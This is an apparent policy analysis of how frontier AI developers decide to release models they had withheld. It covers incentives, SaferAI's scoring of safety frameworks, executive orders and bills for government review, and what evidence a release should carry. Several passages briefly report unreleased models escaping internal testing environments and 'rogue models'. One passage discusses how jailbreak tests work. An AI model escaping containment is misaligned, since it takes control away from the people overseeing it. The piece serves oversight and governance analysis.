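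A developer probably bears only a small share of the losses from cyberattacks that use its model, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, if any. Fines don't increase that share much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. By comparison, Anthropic promised Project Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in free usage. Reputation is a stronger restraint, at least for harms that the public can trace to a particular company.

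### The critics' case

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, argued in a letter to US Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They also complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control.

The companies' own statements give that complaint some support. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's models were among those that escaped internal testing environments over the summer.

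Developers are under pressure to earn revenue. Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after filing to sell shares. In the run-up to its own share sale, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article also gives a more favourable reading, that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. That is a fair point about large organisations, but dividing up the work also makes it harder for outsiders to learn who objected to a release.

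A developer can end up with selective evidence even if everyone is honest. While it withholds a model, it has a reason to keep testing until the model passes, and then to stop. It has much less reason to keep testing a released model until it fails. Suppose a withheld model is still too dangerous, and each month's tests have a 10% chance of missing this. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model passes at least once within six months is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47).

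Companies have also changed their policies close to a release decision. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before it released Fable 5. Stelling and colleagues describe a clearer case at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published the following month, omitted them.

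OpenAI's record is more mixed. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that the company might already have crossed its own Critical line. Under its policy, OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It released Astra, its first Critical model, about two weeks after announcing that it was rewriting the policy. OpenAI did apply the existing threshold and delay the model for more tests. But it also writes the standard for ending the halt, so outsiders cannot independently judge whether it waited long enough.

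### Whether withholding is itself publicity

Some critics distrust a company's decision to withhold a model as well as its later decision to release it. They think the company calls the model too dangerous to release because this makes it sound impressive. Sceptics said this about GPT-2 and Project Glasswing. When Amodei published his proposals in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy.

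The usual reply is that a company gives up sales while it withholds a model. It does, though Anthropic probably gave up less because it was short of computing power. Alarming publicity can also backfire. Anthropic's descriptions of its models helped persuade officials to take Fable 5 offline in June.

Independent tests are better evidence of the danger, because their results don't depend on Anthropic's motives. The AI Security Institute and Epoch AI both found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at carrying out attacks, so Anthropic did not invent the danger.

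A company that calls its own product dangerous normally loses money by doing so, which makes the statement more believable, although the publicity it attracts weakens this reason for trust. The company gains money if it later calls the product safe enough to sell, so outsiders should ask for more evidence for the release than for the decision to withhold. They shouldn't treat the earlier caution as proof that the later judgement is sound.

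### What company policies say about sufficient safeguards

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest standard they could envisage. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

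The criteria that matter most for reversing a decision gave these results.

| What the framework should contain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of how well safeguards against misuse must work | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| A measurable standard for those safeguards | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Proof that the safeguards meet the standard | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Outside verification of this | 10% | 25% | 25% |
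| A commitment to stop until safeguards are sufficient | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Companies explain fairly well who will decide whether to release a model, but not what would have to be true before they could release it. OpenAI, for instance, requires that safeguards resist jailbreaks, that monitoring detect harmful use, and that only vetted users have access to some abilities. No company sets a measurable threshold for such requirements, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeding.

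None of the 65 criteria covers how a company would reverse a decision to withhold a model. The closest are the commitment to stop until safeguards are sufficient and the procedure for going ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a board committee oversees those leaders. The board can reverse a decision, but its members have a duty to the same company. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

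The scores measure published commitments, so a careful company with a short policy scores worse than one that breaks a detailed policy. The weights are a matter of judgement. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for its policy of May 2025, not the version 3.0 that replaced it. But the most important finding here, that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, depends little on judgement, and anyone can check it by reading the policies.

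*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international rules are converging on a requirement that companies write and publish safety frameworks. If a framework contains no pass mark, a regulator enforcing it can't say that a company released a model too soon.

### Other ways of making the decision

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In September it called them something to aspire to, and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage.

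The alternatives to trusting the developer's judgment give governments a larger role. Some already exist, including testing by government institutes and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. Others are proposals, including Amodei's and two bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as among the strongest so far.

| Arrangement | Who decides on release | Evidence | Power to stop or undo a release | Status in December 2026 |
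|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews | OpenAI | Its own tests and written arguments | OpenAI can stop a release or withdraw a hosted model | Company policy, still developing |
| Testing by government institutes | The developer | The institutes' own tests | The institutes have none | Mostly voluntary |
| Executive order of 2 June | The developer | Classified hacking tests and early access | The order creates none | Signed, with voluntary participation |
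| Amodei's proposal | The developer, subject to a government veto | Compulsory tests by a qualified third party | Government could block or reverse it | A company's proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act | A new federal regulator | Federal evaluations | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer, subject to a regulator's veto | Evaluators placed inside companies | Regulator could block dangerous models | Discussion draft, not law |

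A safety case is better than a bare announcement because the company has to write down an argument that others can challenge, though it helps outsiders only if they can read it. OpenAI can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, but the people who give the order work for OpenAI.

Government institutes have no stake in sales, but they can't make a company wait for their results. The AI Security Institute was still developing its attack on Fable 5 when Anthropic launched the model. A law could require the institutes' approval, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as the US government testing centre CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent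 than a new industry of private assessors.

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered" under the order because their hacking abilities are serious enough. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the order expressly bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead.

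The government has gone beyond asking developers to cooperate voluntarily. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery for review it creates. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before each release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

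Amodei's proposal resembles US aircraft regulation. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, or reverse its release. Axios expected critics to say that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance. That objection is partly met by the computing threshold, which would exempt small companies, but a rival trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to pass the same tests.

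Under the MONITOR Act, a developer that had withheld a model would need the regulator's approval to release it, whatever reason it gave for changing its mind. The SAFE AI Act would go further in other ways, by making developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held over that period, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would grow 32-fold (2^(18/3.6) = 32).

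A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, though it sets no binding federal safety standards. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse unless members reintroduce them. Agreement may be hard to reach, since industry, civil society and labour groups opposed an earlier draft from two of the FRONTIER Act's supporters in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

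### Objections to government control

Honest users go without the model while the government reviews it. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology moves faster than any law and that freezing perfect rules in place won't work. He would rather have independent verifiers compete for the work and be held accountable for the results. This could be faster, but if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the conflict of interest returns. Amodei's version reduces that problem by having the government authorise and inspect the verifiers. A law could also set a deadline for each review. The 30 days in the executive order would be short compared with the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

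Companies also need to know what standard they have to meet. The executive order's hacking tests are classified, so a developer may not learn the threshold until the NSA's director has set it, although officials can share their assessments with developers. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but the pass mark doesn't need to be secret too. A government standard is also unlikely to be less clear than the companies' own, which are very vague.

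The most serious objection is that the government could misuse its power for political ends. The June shutdown added to this worry, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and officials published no evidence for their fears. The NSA also has an interest, because it breaks into foreign computer systems and could use the models it reviews. Amodei would limit the government's power to his four kinds of risk and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

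Those limits might not hold, but officials already have a power that lacks them. The practical choice is between a written procedure and an improvised one, and a company can much more easily challenge an official who breaks a written procedure. Both leading developers now say they want legal requirements, and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. A new law would also have to restrict the use of export controls against released models, or officials could still use those controls to bypass it.

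No American law can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, which limits how much danger an American veto on releases can prevent, and for how long. But as long as American developers have the most capable models, that limit is not a reason to let them judge the safety of their own models.

These are good arguments for giving any regulator a narrow power, a deadline and a duty to publish its reasons, but the developer is still not a neutral judge. It is probably best for developers to run most of the tests, for outsiders to repeat the important ones, and for a government to have the power to stop a release when the two disagree.

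### What an outsider would need to check a reversal

A developer that releases a model it once withheld should say which of the four possible reasons it relies on, since each needs different evidence.

| Reason for release | What the developer should publish |
|---|---|
| Better safeguards | The pass mark and when it was set, the testers' skill, time and access, and every kind of jailbreak that worked |
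| Better defences | The share of vulnerable systems that have installed the repairs, not only the number of flaws found |
| Equal tools elsewhere | The name of the other model, the same tests run on both, and the date of the baseline |
| First estimate too high | The original estimate, the evidence for it, and the design of the later trial |

A test of safeguards needs many attempts to be good evidence. Suppose safeguards pass if fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. If the true rate were 1%, a test with 300 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). So 300 failed attempts in a row are fairly good evidence that the safeguards pass, while 20 are almost no evidence. But this holds only for attackers like the testers. With Fable 5, a few government experts got further in hours than a private bug bounty did.

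The developer should list every round of tests since it withheld the model, including those the model failed, so that readers can tell a real improvement from a lucky pass. If it has changed its policy since then, it should publish the old and new wording and explain why it made the change. It should state what would make it withdraw the model after release.

Some of this evidence, such as the text of a working jailbreak, would help attackers. Outside testers can examine it privately, but their conclusions are worth much less if the developer can edit them. None of the twelve frameworks contained a promise not to interfere, though a company with good evidence would lose almost nothing by making one.

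Anthropic met part of this standard with Fable 5. It published how long the testers worked and what they achieved, including the AI Security Institute's unwelcome progress. But it had not named a pass mark in April, so readers could not tell whether the results met a standard that Anthropic had chosen before seeing them. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would have to let outsiders check all of this beforehand.
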